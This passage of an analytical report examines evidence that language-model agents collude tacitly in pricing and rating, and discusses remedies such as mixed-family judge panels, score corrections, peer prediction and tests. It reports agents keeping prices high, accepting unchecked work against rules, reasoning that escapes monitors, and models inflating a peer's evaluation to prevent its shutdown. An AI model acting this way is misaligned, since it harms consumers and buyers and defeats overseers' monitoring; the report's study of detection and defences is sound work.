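The best evidence that language models can collude without agreeing to comes from pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers over 300 rounds. After each round, an agent received both prices and its own sales and profit. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. The agents could not communicate, and neither was told that its competitor was a computer or that it was the same model.

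The researchers tried two versions of the instructions. In the first, they repeated the importance of profit, and in the second, they pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions. They were higher with the first, where the sellers' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the first version, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

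Fear of retaliation seems to be part of why the agents kept prices high. When their written plans mentioned price wars, it was nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether such plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier rounds and replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. The agents also loosely followed each other's price changes. After a competitor cut its price by a dollar, a seller cut its own by about 10 cents under the first set of instructions and about 2 cents under the second.

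The size of the effect depends on the model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first set of instructions, prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs but above the monopoly level in about 5%. With the second set, the average price was below the competitive level.

Keppo and colleagues tested which differences between sellers make collusion harder. Most of their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1. The researchers made an agent "patient" by telling it to maximize profit over a longer period.

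| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A 32-billion-parameter and a 14-billion-parameter model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
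| Five patient agents | 3% |

A Q-learning program, which uses an older method of learning by trial and error, kept prices near the competitive level, apparently because it couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. When the agents differed only in model size, the final price barely changed, but they took longer to settle on it. The larger model set the price, and the smaller one followed.

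This last result suggests that mixing large and small models wouldn't be enough to prevent collusion in a marketplace. But both sizes were versions of DeepSeek-R1, so the result doesn't show what would happen between two unrelated language models.

### Would the agents' reasoning give them away?

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, so a regulator or marketplace might hope to detect collusion by reading it. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested this idea on nine models in markets with two and three sellers. They compared the factors each agent said affected its prices with the factors that statistically predicted those prices. They also compared the agent's stated intention, such as to compete or cooperate, with what it did.

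Models that described their reasoning more accurately did not price more competitively. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intention accurately but misdescribed how its prices depended on other factors. With three sellers, GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of which competitors it was responding to, yet its prices stayed above the competitive level. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring models' reasoning isn't enough by itself to catch collusion.

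*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, reports pricing experiments in which DeepSeek-R1 agents tended to collude even when instructed not to. The researchers could also steer the agents toward extreme collusion or strong competition, and another language model could not detect this from the agents' reasoning.

A rater's explanation is likely to be even less useful when the cause is shared bias, because there is no intention to collude for it to reveal. The retailer's agent could accurately explain that it scored the script 95 for its clear code and thorough comments. It wouldn't mention the customers with two spellings, because it never thought of them.

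### Where the comparison with pricing fails

A seller has a reason to keep prices high because it earns more that way, but a buyer's agent usually earns nothing by giving a high rating. The sellers in these experiments also faced the same competitors for hundreds of rounds and saw every price, whereas the retailer may hire the coding agent only once.

Retaliation may also be weaker in markets for services. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated a market in which experts could provide too little treatment or too much, or overcharge. Repeated dealings did little to keep the experts honest, because the AI customers didn't punish those who cheated them. A rater has less reason to fear punishment for an honest review if agents seldom punish even a seller that has cheated them.

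Price collusion had almost disappeared by the time there were five sellers, but shared bias doesn't weaken as raters are added, because it doesn't depend on raters watching each other. If more of the raters run on the seller's model, the seller's average rating rises. Favoritism that persists among hundreds of raters who have never dealt with each other would therefore suggest shared bias.

### When two agents approve each other's work

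*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studies a setting closer to rating. Two agents each check a short Python program, then decide whether to accept the other's work. The rules let an agent accept only if it has seen the complete record of its partner's checks. But the records are at least 2,000 characters long, and the agents can exchange only messages of up to 200 characters, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. Agents earn points for verdicts that match the actual quality of the work, however, and accepting usually earns more points than rejecting.

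GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite all learned to accept summaries instead. Cahyono counts this as collusion when both agents in a pair do it. For each model, Cahyono saved 15 histories in which a pair had colluded twice, then restarted them with one thing changed.

Agents often kept accepting after they were told that rewards had stopped. Both agents in a pair accepted in 56% of later rounds for GPT-6-Luna, 100% for DeepSeek and 97% for Gemini, compared with 0% for pairs that had never received a reward. Erasing both agents' memories reduced the rate to zero for all three models.

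Next, one agent in each pair was replaced with a copy that had no memory of earlier rounds. With the reward off, the newcomer never accepted its partner's work. But the remaining agent still accepted the newcomer's work 73% of the time for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini.

An agent trading favors should stop when its partner gives nothing back. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini accepted less often than they had with their old partners, when their rates were 88% and 100%, so the partner's behavior had some influence. But most of the behavior looks more like habit than exchange. Cahyono similarly argues that the agent has learned to treat a summary as enough evidence, whoever its partner is.

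The models' response to penalties also suggests that they accept improperly out of habit. Taking away 10 points for each improper acceptance had no significant effect on any of the three models. When a message explained the penalty, the rate of improper acceptance fell to 19% for GPT-6-Luna but stayed above 80% for the other two. In Garra's pricing experiment, by contrast, charging agents for the expected damages from high prices brought prices close to the competitive level. A warning in the instructions had a smaller effect.

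When an agent was replaced with a different model and rewards continued, both agents were accepting again within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when two different models started without any history. So a habit that began between two copies of one model can continue with a partner from another company.

The experiment is an imperfect model of a marketplace, because the rule was impossible to follow and accepting a summary was a sensible way around it. Once the agents could exchange full records, they rejected nearly all the faulty work the experimenter had planted. The retailer's agent could form a similar habit of approving scripts based on the seller's own test report. It would be more likely to break the habit if it could run the tests itself.

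### Is shared lineage enough?

Ratings can look collusive without any expectation of reward. The argument is short:

1. Every copy of a model has the same tendencies, both in the work it produces and in the work it rates highly.
2. Those tendencies favor work that resembles the model's own.
3. Many buyers' agents and many sellers' agents run on the same model.
4. Buyers' agents on that model will therefore tend to overrate sellers' agents on that model, even if none of them has ever dealt with another.

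If these agents sometimes buy and sometimes sell, they will tend to overrate each other. The records would then show a group whose members all rate each other highly, even though each agent was only applying its own taste.

There is good evidence that models can act alike without trying to. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with no right answer, such as choosing among five times of the week. They compared the results with a 2010 study by Bardsley and colleagues, which put the same questions to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The scores measure how often two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer, with 1 being the level expected from random choice. The model figures here combine several large models from the same family.

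| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam questions, asked only to pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam questions, asked to coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham questions, asked only to pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham questions, asked to coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Aharon and colleagues found that people gave matching answers much more often when they tried to. Models matched nearly as often without being asked to coordinate as when they were asked, so most of their agreement came from shared tendencies rather than reasoning about one another. Models from one family also coordinated better than a mixed group, because their answers were less varied.

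*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) found a similar difference in the stag hunt, a game in which players do best if they all take a risk, but a player who takes it alone loses out. Without communication, agents from four different families never coordinated. In a version with coalitions of agents from the same family, cooperation reached 52.2%. The study suggests similar training as a possible reason, but doesn't test it.

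A shared bias can also do more harm once others adapt to it. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a shopping platform, six sellers and an AI buyer with known biases, such as a preference for products near the top of a list. The platform and the sellers never communicated, and each learned by trial and error what earned it the most. Consumers' benefit fell by 27.0% when only the platform adapted. It rose by 9.6% when only the sellers adapted, because the better sellers could afford more promotion. When both adapted, it fell by 37.1%, more than twice the 17.4% fall expected from adding the two separate effects.

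The buyer in that simulation was a formula, not a language model, and the harm depended on the biases built into that formula. But the mechanism could apply to ratings. Sellers might learn which style of report earns high scores from the most common model, and a marketplace might learn that showing the highest-rated agents first brings in more fees, even if neither knows that the model is biased.

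### Objections to the argument

"Collusion" is the wrong word for what raters with a shared bias do, because they have no common aim and may gain nothing from it. Nobody punishes an honest rater either, but that alone doesn't rule out collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that two sellers can reach near-monopoly prices with strategies that contain no threats, and suggests that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to expand. But those sellers were choosing prices to raise their own profit. The distinction matters in practice because a marketplace can't deter raters from a deal they never made.

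A second difficulty, and a serious one, is that companies give their agents different instructions and tools, so two agents running on the same model may behave differently. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 chose Anthropic's software kit far less often when it ran outside Claude Code.

Pricing experiments suggest that different instructions may weaken a shared tendency without removing it. When Fish and colleagues gave two sellers different versions of the instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the profit-focused version charged less than it did against a copy with the same instructions. For ratings, the content of the instructions probably matters more than whether they differ. For example, telling the retailer's agent to look for customers with two spellings would fix that error, but telling it to be polite would not.

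Buyers also have reason to want honest ratings, since they need to know which sellers to hire again. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) found that agents show less favoritism when they have to give something up for it. Chen put agents into groups with arbitrary names and had them divide 10 points between a member of their own group and an outsider. When the agents couldn't keep any points themselves, most models gave several more to their own group, and GPT-5.6 Terra gave 9.6 more. When they could keep points, Terra gave its own group 2.3 more. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favoritism based on the label in either version.

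But posting a rating is more like the version where favoritism carries no penalty. The retailer has already paid for the script, and its rating mainly affects later buyers. Even an honest retailer would post the 95, because its agent sees nothing wrong with the script. An incentive to be honest helps only if it leads the agent to check something it would otherwise have missed.

Finally, the bias may be too small to matter. The 2.7-point tilt calculated earlier would hardly look like deliberate collusion, and most agents have too few ratings for anyone to notice it, so there is good reason to doubt that shared lineage alone would produce the striking records described at the start of this section. The bias could still decide close contests between established agents.

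No published experiment appears to have put agents of mixed lineage in a market where they rate each other. The pricing agents didn't rate anyone, Cahyono's agents didn't produce scores for later buyers, and the groups in Chen's study were arbitrary. The argument from shared lineage is therefore an inference from separate findings. A direct test would assign models to buyers and sellers at random, include some work of known quality, and vary whether raters knew the seller's identity and expected to deal with it again.

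### Favoring a peer on purpose

Raters could also favor other agents deliberately. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study, found that models inflated another model's evaluation when a low score would have led to that model being shut down. A bad review in a marketplace usually means less business for an agent rather than shutdown, so the finding doesn't show that ordinary ratings are inflated in this way.

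Raters could also learn favoritism from past interactions and extend it to strangers in their group. In Chen's experiment, when agents had to give up something to award points, what they had seen others do mattered more than the group label. After ten rounds of interaction, 11 of 15 OpenAI models gave their own group about 3.5 to 8 points more than the label alone would explain, and they extended this favoritism to strangers with the same label. When Chen wrote histories in which both groups behaved fairly, the favoritism nearly disappeared. It reversed when the histories showed members of an agent's own group favoring the other group.

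A marketplace that displayed every agent's model next to its past ratings could create similar conditions. Shared bias might produce slightly higher ratings within each model family, and agents that read the records might take this as normal and start favoring their own family on purpose. GPT-6 Astra split points evenly after ordinary interaction but responded strongly to a history written to show polarized groups. But most models gave more weight to an individual's record than to its group when the two conflicted, so a seller with a clear record of good work might be safe from this effect.

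### Why competition law fits badly

Competition law mainly targets agreements between competitors, and in this case there may not be one. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that major economies punish explicit collusion but largely permit tacit collusion, partly because people find it hard to sustain without communicating. The paper questions whether firms that delegate decisions to the same model are still deciding independently. US officials have begun to address the problem for prices. Keppo and colleagues quote a senior Justice Department official's warning about "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement", and Fish and colleagues quote another, Daniel Glad, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." California has also made it easier to bring a case without direct evidence of a conspiracy. The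 law fits ratings even less well than prices, because the retailer and the coding company are customer and supplier, not competitors, and neither chose to favor the other. Affonso identifies the same gap in markets where platforms and sellers separately exploit an AI buyer's biases, since the harm comes from incentives that happen to align. A competitor that lost work to the coding agent could show that the ratings were wrong, but would struggle to identify anyone who had agreed to distort them.

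## What makes ratings between agents more independent?

Even when raters aren't colluding, a marketplace can make their ratings more independent by changing which agents rate, how it combines their ratings, or what they check before they rate. Any such change has to address both the raters' bias toward their own model families and the errors that similar raters share, which are separate effects.

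| Remedy | Effect on the tilt | Effect on shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Panels from several families | Reduces it | Helps only when most of the panel sees the fault |
| Correcting scores for family | Removes what the marketplace can measure | Stops similar ratings from counting too much, but leaves the errors in place |
| Changing the judge | Reduces it, with side effects | Little or none |
| Paying raters whose reports predict other ratings | None by itself | Can reward them |
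| Penalizing sellers for complaints | Depends on who complains | Helps only if buyers notice the harm |
| Tests and measured outcomes | Removes it | Removes errors that the checks cover |

### Panels from several families

Pombal and colleagues tested a committee made up of the largest judge from each of five families, which decided every criterion by majority vote. They then compared each member's leniency toward its own failures with the committee's leniency toward the same failures. As before, a ratio of 1 means no more leniency than toward unrelated models' failures. These are the results on programming problems:

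| Author of the code | Ratio when the author judged it | Ratio when the committee judged it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The ratio fell significantly for every author except Qwen. On simple writing instructions, chance could explain all the changes.

The committee still treated GPT-5's code leniently, but GPT-5 had only one of the five votes. For the committee to pass one of GPT-5's failures, at least two judges from other companies had to pass it too. Much of the remaining ratio of 4.2 therefore probably comes from mistakes that are hard for any model to spot, and outvoting one biased judge can't fix those.

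Pombal and colleagues conclude that including accurate judges matters more than including many model families, but their analysis doesn't establish this. For all 2,497 possible committees of two to six judges, they looked at what predicted the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of the committee's vote. Committees with more accurate members had higher averages, probably because GPT-5 is both the most accurate judge and the one with the highest ratio. A better reason to want accurate judges comes from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which three leading models made similar mistakes but were right far more often than ten weaker, more varied judges.

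A panel should also exclude models related to the seller's model. GPT-5 was 12 times as likely to pass failing code from gpt-oss-120B as failing code from unrelated models, and gpt-oss-120B was 9 times as likely to pass failing code from GPT-5.

### Does a second opinion need to come from another family?

A cheaper alternative to a panel is to have one model review another's verdict. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, had a second model read the first one's reasoning and then give the final answer. They tested four biases other than self-preference by adding a misleading cue to factual questions. The cue was a claim that most people chose a certain answer, an expert endorsement, an irrelevant remark, or the user's own opinion. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with 200 questions per cue.

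| Models, in order | Majority | Experts | Irrelevant remark | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B alone | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, then Qwen2.5-72B | 83.5 | 74.0 | 92.7 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, then GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, then GLM-5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, then Kimi K2.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 |

On the expert cue, the same-family pair gained 7.5 points over Qwen2.5-72B alone, less than half the 16.3 points gained with GPT-4o. On the user's opinion, it did better than the pair with GPT-4o. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Qwen2.5-72B judges last in the same-family pair but first in the others. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well another model from the same family would correct Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts.

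A model from another family was not necessarily a good reviewer. Of the five outside reviewers, only GPT-4o clearly improved on Qwen2.5-72B's average across the four cues. With the majority cue, Kimi got 87.5% correct by itself but only 40% after reading Qwen's reasoning. This suggests that a marketplace should collect a rater's verdict before showing it anyone else's, and should test reviewers on the kind of error it wants them to catch. When Wang and colleagues chose a reviewer for each cue based on its results on separate questions, accuracy rose to 88.4%, compared with 82.4% when they always used GPT-4o. But their method only works if the person using it knows which cue is present.

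### Correcting the scores

A marketplace that knows each rater's family can leave the raters alone and adjust their scores. Suppose its records show these average ratings out of 100:

| | Family A's work | Family B's work |
|---|---|---|
| Family A's raters | 88 | 80 |
| Family B's raters | 78 | 82 |

A's raters give A's work 10 points more than B's raters do. Part of this gap may be the general generosity of A's raters, *g*, and the rest is the family lift, δ, so δ + *g* = 10. B's raters give B's work 2 points more than A's raters do. Here the generosity of A's raters narrows the gap, so δ − *g* = 2. The solution is δ = 6 and *g* = 4.

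Suppose a coding agent built on A has eight ratings from A's raters, averaging 94, and two from B's raters, averaging 78, for a plain average of 90.8. The marketplace subtracts the lift of 6 from A's ratings, then evens out the difference in generosity by subtracting another 2 points from A's ratings and adding 2 to B's. The averages become 86 and 80, and the agent's score falls to 84.8.

The marketplace can also limit how much eight similar raters count. If errors within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the earlier formula gives an effective number of 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.5) ≈ 1.78 for A's raters and 2 ÷ (1 + 0.5) ≈ 1.33 for B's. Using these as weights gives

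score = (1.78 × 86 + 1.33 × 80) ÷ (1.78 + 1.33) ≈ 83.4

However many raters A adds, together they count as at most two independent raters. Even two is too high, because that limit would require the two families to be independent, but models from different companies also share many mistakes.

The subtraction removes the tilt, and the weights stop a popular family from drowning out the others. Neither corrects a fault that everyone missed.

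Estimating the lift takes a lot of data. With yes-or-no ratings, about half of them positive, the standard error of the lift is 0.5/√*n*, where *n* is the number of ratings in each of the four cells. Measuring a lift of 0.067 with a standard error of 0.02 would take about 625 ratings per cell, or 2,500 in total, and more if the raters' errors are correlated. A marketplace can get that many by pooling ratings of many sellers, but if buyers' agents mostly hire within their own family, the two cross-family cells will fill slowly. The jobs also need to be comparable across cells. If A's buyers give A's agents the easier jobs, the lift will look larger than it is, so the marketplace should send some finished jobs, chosen at random, to raters from other families.

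The two-family table also gives only the average lift. Estimating each family's lift separately requires at least three families, and this matters because judges differ. Of the 20 models that Yang and colleagues tested with pairs of equally good answers, eight favored their own answers, nine disfavored them, and three showed no clear bias. Subtracting the same number of points from every family's ratings of its own work would therefore worsen the bias of judges that already disfavor their own answers.

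Raters could game the correction by lying about which model they use. An agent from family A that claimed to come from a rare family would avoid the deduction, and its ratings would count for more. If a thousand raters from family A together count as two, and a single rater from another family counts as one, that single rater has 500 times the weight of each rater from A. A competitor would need only one false identity to damage a seller's score.

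The marketplace could try to detect lineage instead of relying on what developers declare. Wang and colleagues compared their nine models by how they responded to the same five prompts. By this measure, Qwen and GPT models were about as similar to each other as models within one family. Five prompts may be too few to tell them apart, or company names may be the wrong way to group models, in which case the marketplace should base its weights on measured similarity. An agent could evade detection by responding to the test prompts with one model and writing its ratings with another.

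### Changing the judge

Some remedies try to make the judge less biased. Yang and colleagues changed only the judge's instructions, asking it to choose the better of two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. The idea is that a familiar style is less likely to sway five narrow decisions than one broad one.

In four judges with strong self-preference, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Much of that reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%, from about 31 points to 9. The bias of the other three must therefore have fallen by only 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the overall figure was calculated. The judges remained about as good at recognizing clearly better answers, though the longer evaluation cost more to run. Simply asking a judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes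 increased the bias slightly.

A marketplace could instead choose judges that are already fair. Only three of the 20 models in that study had little bias and also recognized a clearly better answer at least 80% of the time: DeepSeek-V3-0324, Grok-4-Fast and Kimi-Linear. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating these tests because a judge's behavior can change between versions.

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) changed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, which are the numbers each layer of the model produces as it processes text. They added a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations of one layer. They built the vector in two ways. The first was to subtract the average activations during biased votes from the average during unbiased ones. The second was to adjust the vector step by step until it made the unbiased vote more likely.

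The judge compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three outside models decided which were better. The table shows how often each method reversed the judge's original vote. A good method would score high in the first column and low in the other two.

| Method | Undeserved votes for itself | Deserved votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on preferred votes | 49% | 11% | 8% |
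| Difference in averages, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Difference in averages, authors labeled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Step-by-step adjustment, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Step-by-step adjustment, authors labeled | 23% | 78% | 83% |

The 97% should be read alongside the other columns. With the first kind of vector and hidden authors, the judge chose GPT-3.5's summary in 87% of cases where its own deserved to win, so it was mostly voting against itself regardless of which summary was better. Further training corrected only half of the undeserved votes but overturned far fewer deserved ones. A reminder about self-preference in the instructions corrected none of the undeserved votes.

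These results come from one small model and one kind of task, and much of the apparent bias on that task may have been uncertainty. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which marketplaces don't have for GPT or Claude. A judge that no longer favors its own style may still miss the customers listed under two spellings.

### Paying for honest ratings

Peer prediction is a way to pay raters for honest reports when nobody knows the right answer. A rater earns more if its report helps predict what another rater will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models, using a third model, the "expert", to make the predictions:

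reward = log P(second report, given the first) − log P(second report)

Suppose the expert thinks there is a 50% chance that a second rater will call the retailer's script faulty. The first rater reports that the script drops customers, and the expert raises its estimate to 80%. The first rater then scores log(0.8 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.47 if the second rater does call the script faulty, and log(0.2 ÷ 0.5) ≈ −0.92 if not. Empty praise would leave the estimate at 50% and score 0 in either case.

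When all participants have the same expectations about how reports are related, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no rater can gain by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives higher rewards. Qiu and colleagues prove that nearly the same result holds when expectations differ, provided that the pool of raters and experts is large and their expectations are drawn independently from one population. In one experiment, they used this method to reward a model that had learned to deceive, and it regained most of its lost accuracy. The expert was a model with only 135 million parameters.

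But paying raters to be honest doesn't help when they, like the retailer's agent, can't see the fault. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) states the assumption that, once the true quality of the work is known, one rater's impression reveals nothing more about another's. This assumption fails whenever two copies of the same model make the same mistake.

Shared mistakes can even pay better than careful work. Suppose half of all scripts drop customers and, independently of that, half have long comments.

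1. Two careful raters test the scripts. Each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so they agree on 82% of scripts. Their average reward is 0.82 × log(0.82 ÷ 0.5) + 0.18 × log(0.18 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.22.
2. Two copies of one model approve any script with long comments. They always agree, and each earns log(1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.69.
3. A careful rater paired with one of these copies earns nothing on average, because knowing whether a script drops customers doesn't help predict whether it has long comments.

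Researchers found this weakness in human raters long before language models were used as judges. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) gives the example of students who grade essays by glancing at the author's name and the grammar. If these superficial clues produce more agreement than careful reading does, peer prediction rewards careless grading more. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which online workers quickly learned to coordinate on untruthful reports that paid better. Language models with the same weights wouldn't need to learn to coordinate.

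A method that tolerates collusion can have the same weakness. The one in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) allows for any collusion among unreliable raters, but assumes that the reliable ones make independent errors.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that peer prediction can't prevent collusion whenever raters can coordinate on clues that take little effort to observe. They instead recommend spot checks, in which a trusted evaluator checks a random share of the items. Raters are rewarded on those items for agreeing with the evaluator, and on the rest regardless of their ratings. This gives stronger incentives than many forms of peer prediction and uses fewer trusted evaluations.

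Suppose a marketplace checks 10% of jobs. A rater that tests scripts agrees with the trusted result 90% of the time, and one that reads only the comments agrees 50% of the time. Testing therefore raises the average payment by 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of the reward. If a test costs 20 cents, the reward has to be more than $5 to make testing worthwhile, so this scheme wouldn't work for one-cent purchases. The trusted evaluator also can't be another model that misses the same errors.

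### Penalizing sellers for complaints

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, put the incentive on sellers instead of raters. In their simulated marketplace, AI sellers write product listings and often invent features, even with instructions to be honest. The platform can't verify the listings and sees only the rate of complaints, *D*. It subtracts a penalty from the seller's reputation, *r*, which runs from 0 to 1:

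penalty = *c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ)

The threshold τ allows for the complaints that even an honest seller gets by mistake. The λ*r* term makes the penalty harsher for sellers with a good reputation, because buyers scrutinize them less. The constant *c* sets the overall severity.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% to 96% under the other penalties in the study. The penalty alone barely changed what dishonest sellers wrote, though it reduced their sales. They invented much less when each drop in reputation also came with a note telling them to reconsider their recent changes.

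This design doesn't pay raters to agree, so it avoids the perverse reward in peer prediction. But it still depends on misled buyers complaining more often than satisfied ones. In the main setup, about 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and the penalty starts at a complaint rate of 7.5%. Suppose a coding agent's scripts are faulty in a third of jobs. Ten percent of buyers' agents can recognize the fault, and 60% of those complain when they get it. The other 90% run on a model that overlooks the fault, so they complain only at the usual 5%. The complaint rate on faulty jobs is then 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.5%. Over all jobs it is about 6.8%, which is below the threshold, so the seller isn't penalized.

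Buyers' agents may well miss such problems. When the researchers showed four language models an honest listing and one with invented features, the models chose the dishonest listing at least 80% of the time. The penalty would work much better if complaints were based on what happened after the sale, such as a customer never receiving an invoice. The tilt could also return if buyers' agents were slower to complain about sellers from their own model family. The study leaves colluding sellers to future work.

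### Checks that need no opinion

Pombal and colleagues identified the judges' wrong verdicts on code by running tests. A buyer who can run such tests has no reason to ask a model to judge the code, so GPT-5's leniency toward its own code no longer matters.

However, the test has to cover the right cases. If the retailer's agent writes the test file, it may leave out customers with two spellings and so repeat the shared error in the test. Real records, or tests written by people who know the business, would be safer. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) also warn that agents can learn to pass familiar tests without being good at the job, and suggest generating new tests continually. They recommend assigning verifiers at random so that a seller can't arrange for a friendly one.

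One untested proposal would store the type of check with each result. Automated analysis of the code would count least, running tests would count more, and a review by experts who look for weaknesses would count most. Each kind of work would get its own record. In the proposal's example, one agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate in automated tests, and another has completed 30 security audits with an 85% success rate under expert review. An ordinary average would favor the first agent, but a buyer who needs a security audit should hire the second.

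Measured outcomes can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. A marketplace could record whether a script crashed, how many records needed repair, or whether the buyer asked for a refund, and show these figures separately from opinions. Proof of payment would help confirm that the figures came from a real job. But outcomes can take months to appear, and they don't always reflect the seller's work. For example, sales may fall after a new advertisement because the product is bad or a competitor has cut its price.

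For some work, no test or outcome can fully measure quality. A program can check that a legal memo cites real cases, but it can't determine whether the memo's argument is wise or whether a condolence letter is kind. Ratings of such work will continue to depend on taste, so buyers need to know whose taste they reflect. A marketplace that wants human taste will have to pay people to review some of the work.
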